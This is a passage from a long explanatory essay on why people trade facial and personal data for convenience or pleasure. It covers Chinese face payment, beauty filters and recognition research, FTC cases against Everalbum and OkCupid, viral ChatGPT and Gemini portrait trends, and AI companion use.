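Privacy worries were common in China, but they did not always put people off paying with their faces. In October 2019 the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center surveyed more than 6,000 people. Nearly 80% were concerned that face recognition would lead to leaks of personal information, and 57% were concerned about being tracked. Still, 41% were willing to scan their faces to pay, while 39% were not. At least roughly a fifth of respondents therefore worried about leaks but were willing to pay by face. They may have thought the convenience was worth the risk, or they may have been resigned to it. A filter might win over some of them, but it would not reassure the 39% if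 they object to the data collection.

### How many people pay by face?

Estimates of the uptake of face payment in China vary so widely that they can support almost any conclusion about the filter's effect. The most quoted come from the market research company iiMedia. Its report on the social value of face payment, *2019中国刷脸支付技术应用社会价值专题研究报告* (2019), and *City launches facial recognition payment across subway system*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, give figures from the same series.

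| Date | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 118 million | People registered for face payment | IAPP |
| October 2019 | 41% | Survey respondents willing to pay by face | Reville |
| April 2020 | About 21% | Alipay and WeChat Pay shoppers who paid by face once or twice a week | UBS |
| July 2020 | 16–20% | Users of WeChat's Frog terminals who paid by face | Biometric Update |
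| 2021 | 495 million | Shoppers said to have used face payment | Mortimer and colleagues |
| 2022 | Over 760 million | Users, as forecast in 2019 | iiMedia Research |

Many of the figures differ because they measure different things. Someone who registers once, perhaps to get a discount, counts as a registered user even if she never pays by face again. WeChat's share covers only people at Frog terminals, so it excludes people who shop where there are none.

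Face payment can account for a small share of payments even if a large share of shoppers use it regularly. Suppose 21% of shoppers pay by face one and a half times a week, nobody else does, and every shopper makes 15 payments a week. Face payment would then account for 0.21 × 1.5 ÷ 15, or about 2%, of all payments.

Questions about willingness produce even higher numbers. Mintel's *Alipay encourages facial recognition payment with beautifying filters* reports that almost two thirds of Chinese online shoppers were happy to use biometric identification to pay. The figure in the Nandu survey was 41%. Mintel's question covered fingerprints as well as faces, and online shoppers may be more relaxed about technology than the general population.

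The 495 million figure for 2021 is probably a forecast that later writers mistook for a count. Lim and colleagues describe it as the number of people who preferred to pay by face, and attribute it to iiMedia research from 2019, which cannot have counted users in 2021. The figure also falls between iiMedia's estimate of 118 million for 2019 and its forecast of 760 million for 2022. iiMedia based its series on public data, expert interviews and a survey of 1,357 mobile payment users, according to eMarketer's *Facial Recognition Payment Users in China, 2018-2022* (2019).

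Xinhua's *China's online payment users top 900m* (2022) reports that China had 904 million online payment users. If 495 million people really paid by face in 2021, they would have made up 55% of that total, and uptake would have recovered sharply from its weak level the year before.

More recent evidence is limited. *Understanding continuance intention toward facial recognition payment*, from April 2026, describes face payment as routine for many Chinese consumers, but one of the two works it cites for this dates from 2019. Face payment has clearly lasted in China, where shops, transport systems and hospitals use it. It is unclear how often people choose it when they could pay another way.

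### Tapping a phone, scanning a palm

Alipay has since promoted tap-to-pay, which it introduced in 2024. A customer holds her unlocked phone against a shop's terminal, and the two exchange data over near-field communication (NFC), a radio link that works across a few centimetres. The terminal does not scan her face or show it on a screen where others in the queue could see it.

Tapping avoids the embarrassment that the filter was meant to reduce, but Alipay's move to tapping does not show that embarrassment was the main problem with face payment. Tapping also spares customers from enrolling their faces or opening an app to show a QR code. Alipay is still looking for ways to pay without taking out a phone. In June 2025 Alipay+ (2025), its sister business for international payments, announced the first successful e-wallet payment through smart glasses.

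Amazon's palm payment system in the United States offers a rough comparison, because few people are vain about their palms. Amazon One let customers pay by holding a palm over a scanner. When the service opened at two shops near the company's Seattle headquarters, Fortune (2020) reported that customers enrolled by putting a payment card into a reader once, and needed a mobile number but no Amazon account. Amazon hoped to license the system to rival retailers, and its users included the restaurant chain Panera Bread.

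In early 2026 Amazon announced that it would end its palm ID service in shops on 3 June, citing "limited customer adoption", according to GeekWire's *Amazon is ending its palm ID system for retail* (2026). Amazon promised to delete customers' data. eMarketer's *Why Amazon pulled the plug on palm-scan payments* attributes the closure to privacy fears and a clumsy sign-up, the same two reasons analysts gave for the slow start of face payment in China.

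Few customers used Amazon's palm reader, even though it did not show them an unflattering picture of themselves. A company with a perfect beauty filter would therefore still face other obstacles. The comparison has limits, because Amazon was also closing all its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops, as Retail Dive reported in the same week, so the service would have lost many of its locations anyway. American shoppers could also already pay by tapping a card or phone, so a palm scan saved them little. Amazon kept the service running in healthcare, where patients use it to check in for appointments.

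## What do face filters collect?

Filters in apps such as Snapchat and Instagram can change a face without identifying the person, whereas Alipay's terminals had to recognise the customer as well as retouch her picture. The privacy risk of these filters depends mostly on who receives the picture.

### How a filter follows a face

A filter has to find the face in every frame of video, precisely enough that a pair of cartoon glasses stays on the nose. Kartynnik, Ablavatski and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time Facial Surface Geometry from Monocular Video on Mobile GPUs*, described a method that Google built for phones:

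1. A small neural network finds the face in the camera image and marks a few points on it, such as the centres of the eyes and the tip of the nose.
2. The software rotates the image until the eyes are level, cuts out the face and resizes it to at most 256 by 256 pixels.
3. A second network estimates the positions of 468 points, called landmarks, across the face. Each has two coordinates for its place in the image and one for its depth. Joined together, they form a 3D mesh that fits the face like a wire mask.
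4. The app draws the effect on the mesh. Lipstick goes on the part that covers the lips, and the app can slim a jaw by moving the points along it and stretching the picture to match.

In the next frame the software looks for the face at its last position, so it rarely has to repeat the first step. The most accurate version of the second network took 2.5 milliseconds on an iPhone XS and 7.4 on a Pixel 3. Video at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame, so even phones from 2018 could do this work without a server.

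The points were off by an average of 3.96% of the distance between the eyes, or about 2.5 millimetres on a face whose eyes are 63 millimetres apart. Eleven trained people who marked the same photographs by hand differed from one another by 2.56%.

Phones still use this approach. *Embedded vs. Situated* (2026) describes an app for exercising facial muscles that uses Google's software to create a 468-point mesh from the phone's front camera. Google's *Face landmark detection guide* describes a third network, which infers facial expressions from the landmarks. An app can therefore detect that someone is smiling without identifying her.

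### Tracking and recognising

Landmarks are coordinates that record where the parts of a face are at one moment. Nearly all of them change when a woman turns her head, but many stay roughly the same if another woman takes her place in the same pose.

Face recognition networks turn a picture of a face into a template, a list of often 128 or 512 numbers. They learn to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and different ones for pictures of different people, so the distance between two templates is the software's measure of how similar the faces are.

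According to Google's *Face Detection*, a description of one of the company's models, the model outputs the position, landmarks and angle of a face but nothing about identity. Snap's *Privacy by Product* says that Snapchat's filters, called Lenses, can tell that a nose is a nose but do not identify specific faces.

A mesh records some of a face's proportions, so it is not completely anonymous. Google's version would probably be poor at telling similar people apart, since its errors are millimetres in size and Kartynnik and colleagues did not consider its depth measurements accurate. But a company that has the camera image can compute a template from it without using the mesh.

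### What leaves the phone

Snap says that the data its Lenses use stays on the phone and never reaches its servers, according to a statement to *USA Today* quoted by the fact-checking site Misbar (2022). Snapchat also uses the depth camera on some iPhones to make Lenses fit better. Its privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a catalogue of clauses from company policies, states that Snap uses this depth information in real time and does not store it on its servers or share it.

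Other effects need more computing power than a phone can easily supply. An app that makes someone look forty years older has to generate wrinkles and sagging skin, and if it does this on a server, it must upload the picture. Snap says many of its Lenses now rely on generative AI, so its older assurances about landmarks may not cover everything a Lens does.

These are companies' own descriptions, and outsiders can check only some of them. A researcher can monitor a phone's traffic to see whether it sends a photograph, but cannot see how long the company keeps the photograph or which models it trains with it.

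When a user posts a filtered selfie, the platform receives the image even if the phone did all the retouching.

### Filtered faces are still recognisable

In *OpenFilter*, Riccio, Psomas and colleagues (2022) tested whether a heavy beauty filter works as a disguise. Instagram's filters normally work only on a live camera, so they ran the app on a simulated Android phone, fed it existing photographs as if they came from the camera, and saved the results automatically. They applied eight popular beauty filters to FairFace, a set of 108,501 faces chosen for diversity, and to Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of more than 13,000 photographs of people in the news.

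On average, the filters made faces more alike. For each of six recognition models, the researchers measured the distance between the faces in 500 pairs of FairFace photographs before and after filtering, and the average distance shrank with every model. The size of the change varied a good deal. If the changes followed a bell curve, the reported test statistics imply that about 65% of pairs became more alike with one model and about 91% with another.

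However, some of the similarity may come from lost detail, because beauty filters smooth the skin. Blurring or pixelating the photographs made the faces more alike by comparable amounts, so the filters may not have pushed everyone towards the same nose and cheekbones.

Face recognition software still worked well on filtered photographs. Three recent models were tested on whether two photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild showed the same person. They were right 99.8% of the time on the originals and between 99.4% and 99.6% of the time when different photographs of a person had different filters, which means they made about two to three times as many errors. Accuracy fell to about 96% with the worst filter, which also changed the contrast and colours of the whole image.

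The experiment gives users good reason not to rely on a filter for anonymity, but it does not establish that a face search engine would find the owner of a filtered selfie. Finding one person among millions is harder than comparing two photographs, because even a small error rate produces many false matches.

Riccio and Oliver (2022) used the filtered FairFace pictures in *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse* to test whether the filters favour white people's looks. They took 5,000 faces from each of seven groups and ran two programs that guess a person's race from a photograph. The table gives the average score for "white" before and after filtering.

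| Group | DeepFace, original | DeepFace, filtered | FairFace, original | FairFace, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.4 | 7.2 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| East Asian | 10.8 | 14.0 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| Indian | 10.1 | 15.1 | 42.0 | 45.0 |
| Latino or Hispanic | 20.7 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 29.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 27.7 | 35.4 | 28.6 | 32.1 |
| Southeast Asian | 8.9 | 12.5 | 27.0 | 27.7 |
| White | 53.5 | 57.9 | 76.4 | 81.4 |

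The score rose for every group with both programs, though some of the increases were tiny. The programs are also crude. Even before filtering, the FairFace program correctly labelled only 15.7% of Southeast Asian faces, and it tended to label faces from every group as white. Riccio and Oliver describe their results as preliminary and did not work out which changes raised the scores, though lighter skin is one possibility. They expect stronger effects on sharper photographs than the small ones they used.

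### FaceApp and the fear of foreign servers

In July 2019 millions of people were sharing pictures of themselves made to look old by FaceApp, an app whose developers were based in Russia. Its popularity led people to ask where the photos went, and a widely shared tweet alleged that FaceApp was uploading all of a user's photos.

FaceApp denied this. Alternative Press' *FaceApp responds to privacy concerns after age-filtering viral craze* reproduces a statement in which the company said it uploaded only the picture a user chose to edit. The company said it did most of its processing in the cloud, where it might store a picture so that the user would not have to upload it again for every edit, and that it deleted most images within 48 hours. Its chief executive, Yaroslav Goncharov, told Fortune (2019) that it used Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and the company said no user data went to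 Russia.

The rumour about whole photo libraries was unconfirmed, but the company did confirm that the app sent faces to a server. Fortune reported concern that users might assume the editing happened on their phones. Goncharov had said that FaceApp deleted "most" pictures within 48 hours, but its support team later told Republic World that it deleted all of them, according to *FaceApp claims 'storage encryption' out of nowhere*.

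Chuck Schumer, the US Senate minority leader, asked the FBI to look into FaceApp. The FBI replied that December that it considered any app developed in Russia a potential counterintelligence threat because of the data such apps collect, their privacy terms and the Russian state's legal powers over data inside the country (Axios, 2019). Its argument was about what the Russian government could do, and the passages Axios quoted mention no case of FaceApp misusing a photograph. If FaceApp was right that it kept the pictures outside Russia, those powers would not directly reach them, although the government might still have put pressure on staff with access to the pictures.

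### Ever and the photographs that trained a product

Ever, a photo storage app made by the Californian company Everalbum, attracted less attention than FaceApp, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, documented what the company did with the pictures. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc*, about 12 million people worldwide installed the app. Its appeal was practical, since it freed up space on their phones and sorted their pictures into albums.

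In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature called Friends, which grouped photos by the people in them. Users could label a face "Jane" or "Mom". The company turned on face recognition for all mobile app users and at first gave them no way to turn it off. In May 2018 it began asking users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union for permission to use face recognition, and in April 2019 it began asking everyone else.

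Everalbum began with publicly available face recognition software but soon started building its own. Between September 2017 and August 2019 it combined millions of faces from users' photographs with public datasets to make four training sets. Its scripts chose faces that were sharp and large enough, and whose tag appeared on a minimum number of pictures. A recognition network learns from different pictures of the same person, so a user who had labelled her mother in thirty pictures had helped prepare training data.

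The company discarded the software it had trained on the first two sets. It left people who appeared to live in places where it already had to ask permission out of the third set, and submitted the software trained on that set to a US government laboratory that compares recognition systems. The fourth set included only people who had agreed to face recognition. The software trained on the fourth set ran in the Ever app and became the basis of Paravision, a business that sold face recognition to other companies for security, access control and payments.

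The case is a clear example of secondary use. The people in the fourth set had agreed, when asked, to let Ever use face recognition to create albums of them and their friends, but Ever also used their photographs to help build a commercial product. Paravision's customers received software trained on the photographs, but not the photographs themselves.

Everalbum also told users that it would permanently delete their pictures if they deactivated their accounts. About 36,000 people deactivated their accounts, but the company kept their pictures until at least October 2019. The FTC's two charges concerned this promise and the company's misleading description of users' control over face recognition. The commission did not charge the company separately for selling software trained on users' faces.

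In January 2021, Everalbum agreed to a settlement, which the FTC later finalized in a 4–0 vote. The company had to delete the photos of users who had left, the face templates of people who had not consented, and any recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The app has since closed, according to JOLT Digest's *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc*.

### Dating photographs at a recognition company

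The full details of a similar case emerged only in 2026. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that in September 2014 the founder of the AI company Clarifai emailed a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid to ask for data, writing that the site must have "a HUGE amount" of it. OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photographs, along with demographic and location information.

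The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, which did not pay for the data or sign any contract limiting its use. OkCupid's privacy policy said that users could opt out of this kind of sharing, but the company never told them it was happening. When users asked about it following a 2019 *New York Times* article, OkCupid told them that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was false.

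OkCupid and its parent's affiliate settled in March 2026. MediaPost's *OKCupid Gave User Photos To Facial Recognition Company, FTC Charges* reports that they neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and agreed not to misrepresent their privacy practices and to file compliance reports for ten years. Reuters notes that the FTC had no power to fine them for these violations. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. In April Clarifai said it had deleted the photographs and the models trained on them, but it did not tell Reuters how many models there were or how long it had used them.

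People join a dating site to find a partner, and they choose pictures that make them look good. Clear, flattering photographs of faces, labelled with age and sex, are also useful to a company that wants software to recognise faces and estimate both traits, and nobody had to build a pleasing feature to get them.

### Why people use filters and what they know

*Has the Virtualization of the Face Changed Facial Perception?* (Conwill, Anthony and Scheirer, 2024) cites a British survey of women aged 18 to 30 in which 90% had used filters.

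Wei (2024), in *The Role of Facial Enhancement Technology in Online Sales*, brings together three surveys of people who used face-changing apps, especially apps for trying on make-up. Among 473 users in China, people tended to report more use if they found the apps useful and easy, had friends who encouraged them, or thought poorly of their own looks. Thinking poorly of one's looks was also linked to use among 262 Indonesians, but Wei found no significant link between body esteem and use among 221 Chinese social media influencers. The evidence that insecurity drives people to filters is therefore mixed. Some of the appeal is practical, because shoppers can see how a lipstick looks on them before they buy it. All three surveys recruited existing users, partly through their acquaintances, so they cannot show what separates these people from those who avoid filters.

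The social penalty for retouching seems low. Conwill and colleagues ran six surveys, each with between 464 and 517 Americans, using pictures of 485 faces. People mostly rated retouched faces as normal, like the originals, but found faces with virtual masks and similar effects strange. In Herring, Yang and Dainas's *The Filtered Appeal* (2024), 860 American adults watched a male or female actor ask for money to replace a broken laptop. They did not rate the filtered versions as less authentic. Viewers who found the man attractive were slightly more willing to donate to him, a result at the edge of statistical significance, but finding the woman attractive did not predict donations to her.

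Herring and colleagues also describe work by Leong and colleagues, who found that filters visible only to the speaker helped people who were anxious about public speaking online. Alipay hoped for the same kind of effect, in which a filter lowers a barrier.

None of these surveys measured whether users knew where their pictures went. The best behavioural evidence comes from Ever. Of roughly 300,000 users who answered its message about face recognition, about 25% turned it off. Most of them therefore accepted the feature when they had a choice, but the message did not mention Paravision, so the result doesn't show what they thought of it.

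Some fears about face filters go beyond the evidence. Online allegations linking Snapchat's filters to the FBI relied on a patent for face recognition, but Misbar found no sign that Snap was using the patented technology. The tweet about FaceApp also went further than anything the company confirmed. Users may thus overestimate the risk of a filter that only tracks facial landmarks and underestimate the risk of storing thousands of pictures with an unfamiliar company.

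### When a filter poses little risk

Defenders of face filters can fairly reply that most of them run on the phone and do not reveal the user's identity. This argument holds for someone who tries on dog ears and closes the app, provided the app does not send the camera image anywhere. A user can make a rough check by turning off the phone's internet connection. If the filter stops working, it may depend on a server. If it keeps working, the phone is doing the processing, although the app could still send data later.

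The argument is weaker for apps that edit pictures in the cloud, as FaceApp did, or keep a library of them, as Ever did. It also applies only to what an app does today. Ever's users had been storing photos for about two years before the company began using the photos for training, and an update can move a filter's processing to a server without changing how the filter looks.

If a user posts a filtered picture, her risk is about the same as with any other photograph of her face, and it depends on who can see, copy or sell it. A filter could still increase the risk indirectly by leading people who dislike their looks to post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. An A/B test that counted the photographs people posted could measure this.

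## Why did millions upload photos for AI portraits?

Many face filters run on the phone, but chatbots generate portraits on company servers, so users have to upload a photo to get one of themselves. The two best-known waves of these portraits came from OpenAI's ChatGPT. In March and April 2025, people turned snapshots into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. In February 2026, they asked for caricatures of themselves at work.

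### The Ghibli wave

OpenAI released its new image tool to paying subscribers on 25 March 2025 and planned to open it to everyone else later that day. Subscribers used it so heavily that the company waited until 27 March to start a gradual rollout to free users. *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Orosz, 2025), which draws on interviews with two OpenAI engineering leaders, describes a surge of use in India, where the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar posted Ghibli-style pictures. One of the two leaders, Srinivas Narayanan, said his family there was sharing old photos that ChatGPT had redrawn.

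Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that over 130 million users made more than 700 million images in the first week of ChatGPT's new image generation, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*. His count does not separate portraits from logos or landscapes, but if one user in twenty uploaded a photo of a person, that would be 6.5 million people. On 31 March, Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that ChatGPT had added a million users in an hour. He also asked people to "please chill on generating images" in a post quoted by Fortune (2025).

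The first outside estimates were much smaller. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that app downloads grew 11% that week, weekly users 5% and in-app purchase revenue 6%, according to Reuters' *Ghibli-style AI art frenzy pushes ChatGPT to record user surge* (2025).

Timing explains much of the gap. Sensor Tower's week ended on Sunday 30 March, three days after free users began to get the tool and one day before the million sign-ups in an hour. Pandey (2025) reported for Sensor Tower in *MMM* that downloads rose by 216% and weekly users by 27% in the following week.

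The percentages also start from a large base. Pandey estimates that the app first passed 200 million weekly users in the week of the launch, so a 5% rise meant at least 9.5 million more people. Sensor Tower's figures cover only the phone app, but people could also sign up on the website. An existing user who made ten portraits added ten to Lightcap's total but no downloads.

All the outside estimates are rough. Appfigures' *Instagram And TikTok Have Been Dethroned!* (2025) estimates that ChatGPT had 46 million downloads in March, 28% more than in February, which implies about 9 million a week in February. Applied to that level, the 216% jump Sensor Tower reports would add about 20 million downloads in one week. Yet Nelson's *Image Model Updates Drive 6.5x More AI App Downloads*, which also uses Appfigures data, estimates that the image tool added only 12 million in 28 days. Orosz reports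 OpenAI's own figure of 100 million new users in the first week. Website users and sign-ups that would have happened anyway must explain some of the difference, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

### Did the newcomers stay?

People kept using the image tool after the craze. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, used software to sort about 1.1 million messages by topic. The share about images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7% in the year to July 2025. It spiked in April, then fell, but stayed well above its old level. Because total use also grew nearly sixfold, the number of these messages rose from roughly 9 million to 184 million a day. They include requests to analyse images as well as to make them.

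It is harder to tell whether the people who signed up for a portrait stayed. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages per user grew in every group of people who had signed up in the same period, but they counted only users who were active in a given week. A group could lose half its members and still show growth if the rest sent more messages. They also began tracking each group 90 days after its sign-up period ended, and by then people who came for one picture would probably have left.

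Orosz mentions that new users strained OpenAI's systems by "hanging around", which suggests many returned, but the public part of his article gives no number. ChatGPT's weekly users reached 700 million by the end of July 2025, about twice as many as in late 2024. But the app was already growing quickly before the portraits, and Appfigures did not consider even March's rise a spike.

### A caricature drawn from memory

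The caricature trend took off in the first week of February 2026, according to Citizen Digital's *AI Watch* (2026). People uploaded a photo and asked ChatGPT for a caricature of them and their job "based on everything you know about me". The pictures depended on ChatGPT's lasting memory, a form of capability expansion, as well as on the photo. TechRadar's *I tried the new ChatGPT caricature trend* describes a picture that included books, coffee and a window onto a yard with two dogs much like the writer's own. ChatGPT had taken the window from a remembered description of the writer's office.

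According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, such details can come from saved memories, which are facts that the user asked ChatGPT to remember or that it saved because they seemed useful. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats and, depending on the user's plan and region, on saved files and connected apps such as Gmail. It normally looks for details relevant to a request, but a request for "everything you know" makes almost any detail relevant. The image model then turns the description into a grid of coded pieces called image tokens, and a decoder renders them in several passes, from a blur to a sharp picture.

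The more a user has told ChatGPT, the better the picture is likely to be. In the earlier rule, the pleasure A was fixed, but here it grows with the data. Suppose a new user uploads only a photo. She expects a generic picture worth 1 and sees a risk of 1.5, which gives −0.5, so she doesn't bother. The portrait becomes worthwhile only if she discloses more. If she also describes her job, her desk and her dogs, the picture might be worth 4 and the perceived risk 3, which gives +1.

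A long-standing user has already given OpenAI those details, so the portrait requires her to give up little more than the photo and whatever she reveals by posting the result. The trend therefore suited people who had confided the most. It also gave them a new reason to keep memory on, beyond the usual practical benefit of not having to repeat themselves.

*5 Times The ChatGPT AI Caricature Viral Trend Went Horribly Wrong* (Mukesh, 2026) describes people who were confused or offended by inaccurate caricatures. Anyone who corrects such a picture gives the company a more accurate profile.

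### What OpenAI may keep and use

According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 10 September, the company collects the images people upload and may use them to train its models unless they opt out. These terms apply to personal accounts, and Europeans have a separate policy. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts. The policy also allows OpenAI to use personal data to personalise adverts on its Free and Go plans, depending on the user's settings, but does not specify whether this data includes photos.

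OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them. OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT* explains that uploaded photos are also saved automatically to a separate Library, where they remain even if the user deletes the chat. *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) promises only that "new conversations" will stay out of training once a user opts out. The table also draws on *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, which describes a mode for conversations that do not appear in the user's history.

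| What the user does | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off "Improve the model for everyone" | OpenAI stops training on her new chats | Earlier chats, which the promise does not cover, and storage of all chats |
| Uses a temporary chat | No training on the chat, and no photo in the Library | A copy for up to 30 days, and use of existing memories unless she selects "Unpersonalized" |
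| Turns off memory | ChatGPT stops using memories to personalise answers | Past chats, which can create new memories if she turns it back on |
| Deletes the chat | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days, with exceptions | The photo in the Library and any separate saved memory |
| Deletes the photo from the Library | OpenAI deletes that copy within 30 days, with exceptions | The chat and anything ChatGPT remembered from it |

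One exception is a legal duty to keep data, such as the 2025 court order in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI that required the company to retain chats users had deleted. Another covers chats that OpenAI has already "de-identified" and separated from the account. De-identification works less well for portraits than for text, because a photo of a face can identify someone even without their name. OpenAI says it tries to reduce the personal information in its training data, but does not explain there how it treats faces.

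### Known risks and suspicions

OpenAI receives the original photo even if the user posts only a cartoon, and it must hand over data in response to a valid legal demand. A group photo includes people who may not have agreed to the upload, and the security company Bitdefender advised against sharing other people's faces without their consent. Strangers can also learn from a posted caricature where the user works and what they own.

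Training also carries the risk that a model could reproduce users' photos. *Situating the social issues of image generation models* (2023) reviews evidence that image models can do this with pictures from their training data, and warns that facial images are especially sensitive. That research concerned older models and does not show that ChatGPT has ever reproduced a user's photo.

The suspicion that the Ghibli craze was a ruse to collect faces remains unproved. Orosz's account counts against it, because the engineers expected growth similar to that of an earlier image tool in 2023, and the company delayed the free version when demand exceeded its capacity. ChatGPT could also accept photos before the craze. A later version of the tool preserves what OpenAI calls "facial likeness" when it edits a picture, but a model can do this without identifying the person.

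A company without such a plan can still find new uses for photos it already holds, as Everalbum did. OpenAI's motives in 2025 therefore matter less to users than its terms and whether it follows them.

### Who people hide their photos from

Research on photo privacy suggests that people think mainly about who will see a picture. In *Imago Obscura*, Monteiro, Wu and Das (2025) asked seven experienced image editors to hide sensitive details in photographs. Editors who picked the same photo often hid different things, depending on whom they imagined seeing it. One editor thought of a person whose family might not accept that he was gay. The editors liked AI edits that looked natural, but one complained that the software "generated weird people", so an edit that protects privacy is less appealing if it spoils the picture.

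Monteiro and colleagues then built a tool that points out risks in a photo and offers to edit them out. Fifteen people tried it on their own photos, and it alerted them to risks they would otherwise have missed. The study considered what a person could learn by looking at a photo, and left out automated analysis.

Some people protect themselves from other viewers by sharing photos with the makers of AI apps. In *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision people, one participant did not post pictures of her own child, so she asked AI apps whether a photo had a child in it. Another had ChatGPT turn a photo into an anime-style birthday picture for a friend.

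A cartoon portrait might mislead people in the same way. It hides the user's real face from her followers, so posting it can feel more private than posting a selfie, even though she gave OpenAI a selfie to make it. Neither study tested whether people make this mistake.

### Portrait crazes at rival apps

Google had a similar success in August 2025 with an image model nicknamed Nano Banana, which set off a trend for pictures of people as 3D figurines. Within a week, 10 million people had started using Google's Gemini app, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* by the Google researchers Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026). Nelson's estimates compare several launches over 28 days.

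| Launch | Extra downloads | Extra spending in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT images, March 2025 | 12 million | $70 million |
| Gemini's Nano Banana, August 2025 | 22 million | $181,000 |
| Meta AI's Vibes, a feed of AI videos | 2.6 million | Negligible |
| DeepSeek R1, a text model, January 2025 | 28 million | Not given |

Nelson calculates that image and video launches brought 6.5 times as many extra downloads as ordinary model releases, but he leaves out DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot whose sudden fame brought more extra downloads than any picture tool. He thinks image and video launches did better because people can see and share a picture, while a better answer is hard to show in a screenshot.

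The gap in spending doesn't measure how much people liked the pictures. OpenAI at first gave its tool only to subscribers, so some people had to pay to join in. Android Authority's *That viral Ghibli trend helped ChatGPT make millions of dollars* (2026) notes that Google had already given away many subscriptions in markets such as India. The same article reports that OpenAI's Images 2.0 model started another craze in spring 2026, for pictures of people beside their younger selves.

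The best evidence of what people ask for comes from Tucker-Ray and colleagues, who used software to sort 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 without reading them. In the groups that matched social media trends, nearly 80% of conversations involved people, while memes and absurd humour were the rarest of the features they measured. Typical requests were for Polaroid-style photos, oil paintings and red carpet outfits. This suggests that attractive or striking images of people drew users more than jokes did. But the researchers did not record whether the people pictured were the users themselves.

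### Reward or imitation?

The evidence best fits the explanation that people uploaded photos for the reward. ChatGPT's image launch brought about 4.5 times as many extra downloads as the average of three of its text-model launches, and a change in privacy terms is unlikely to explain the difference. Some of the reward was practical, since people also used the tool for work and school.

Some people may also have joined in because a caricature let them post a picture of themselves even though they disliked their photos. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Caricature Trend Guide* describes a teacher who asked ChatGPT for a caricature after his students told him to update his school profile picture. Nobody has measured how common this motive is.

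The evidence for a misjudgement effect is weak. Another user quoted there wrote that ChatGPT "knows way too much about me" and posted her caricature anyway. She had noticed the data collection, so she either thought the picture was worth it or was resigned to it. Users may get details wrong, for example by assuming that deleting a chat deletes the photo. That mistake comes from how OpenAI stores files, and it counts as a misjudgement effect only if the portrait's charm keeps people from checking. John and colleagues' playful website suggests this could happen. Offering some people a cartoon and others a plain cropped photo, under identical terms, would test it.

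Imitation probably explains much of the timing, especially in February 2026. ChatGPT could already draw portraits and remember past chats in 2025, so people could have made the same request months earlier, but they didn't see other people's caricatures until February. The Spinoff's *There's some scary stuff lurking beneath your funny AI caricatures* (2026) reports that influencers and New Zealand's governing parties joined in. Imitation is harder to separate from the tool's launch in the Ghibli wave, because millions of free users got access in the same few days.

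Imitation can turn a small difference in appeal into a large difference in how many people take part. Suppose 1,000 people each post an AI portrait, and each post reaches 200 people who have not yet made one. If 0.6% of viewers copy the idea, each poster recruits 1.2 others, and about 6,200 people join in the tenth round. If only 0.4% do, each poster recruits 0.8, and about 107 people join in the tenth round. A craze can therefore involve millions of people who each value the picture only slightly, which makes the size of the Ghibli wave weak evidence of how much risk they would have accepted for a portrait.

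Friends' pictures may also make the upload seem safer than it is. A person who sees fifty friends post caricatures without any trouble learns that posting one is socially acceptable, but almost nothing about what will happen to the photos she uploads, because neither she nor her friends can see how the company uses them.

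## What do people give up for comfort from an AI companion?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for a continuing personal relationship. It receives whatever that person tells it over months or years, whereas an AI portrait uses a photo and perhaps a few remembered details. Some companies build apps for this purpose. Replika gives each user a single companion with a face, a room and a diary, while Character.AI lets users choose among many characters. Some people instead confide in general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

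### How many people confide in AI

The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to figures quoted in *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026). Some services report tens of millions of active users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

Download counts overstate how many people use an AI companion at any one time. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports that Replika has had more than 30.7 million downloads but has only about 542,000 monthly users, or fewer than two for every hundred downloads.

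Surveys suggest that many people have at least tried turning to AI for comfort. Rauh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% were regular users. About a third had chosen to discuss something important with a companion instead of a person. In another survey they cite, from June 2025, 70.5% of respondents around the world had used AI for emotional support.

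Emotional conversations are nevertheless a small part of how people use general chatbots. In the study described earlier, Chatterji and colleagues classed 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role play. ChatGPT received roughly 2.6 billion messages a day at the time, so 1.9% was about 50 million a day. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional, and that companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5%.

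The surveys and the usage studies are compatible because the surveys count people and the usage studies count messages. Someone who once asked a chatbot for comfort after a bad day counts fully in a survey, but her few messages that evening are a tiny share of a year of requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas. The usage studies also sort messages by topic, so they would miss a person who asks for help with an email to her sister mainly because she wants reassurance.

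### Why people tell companions so much

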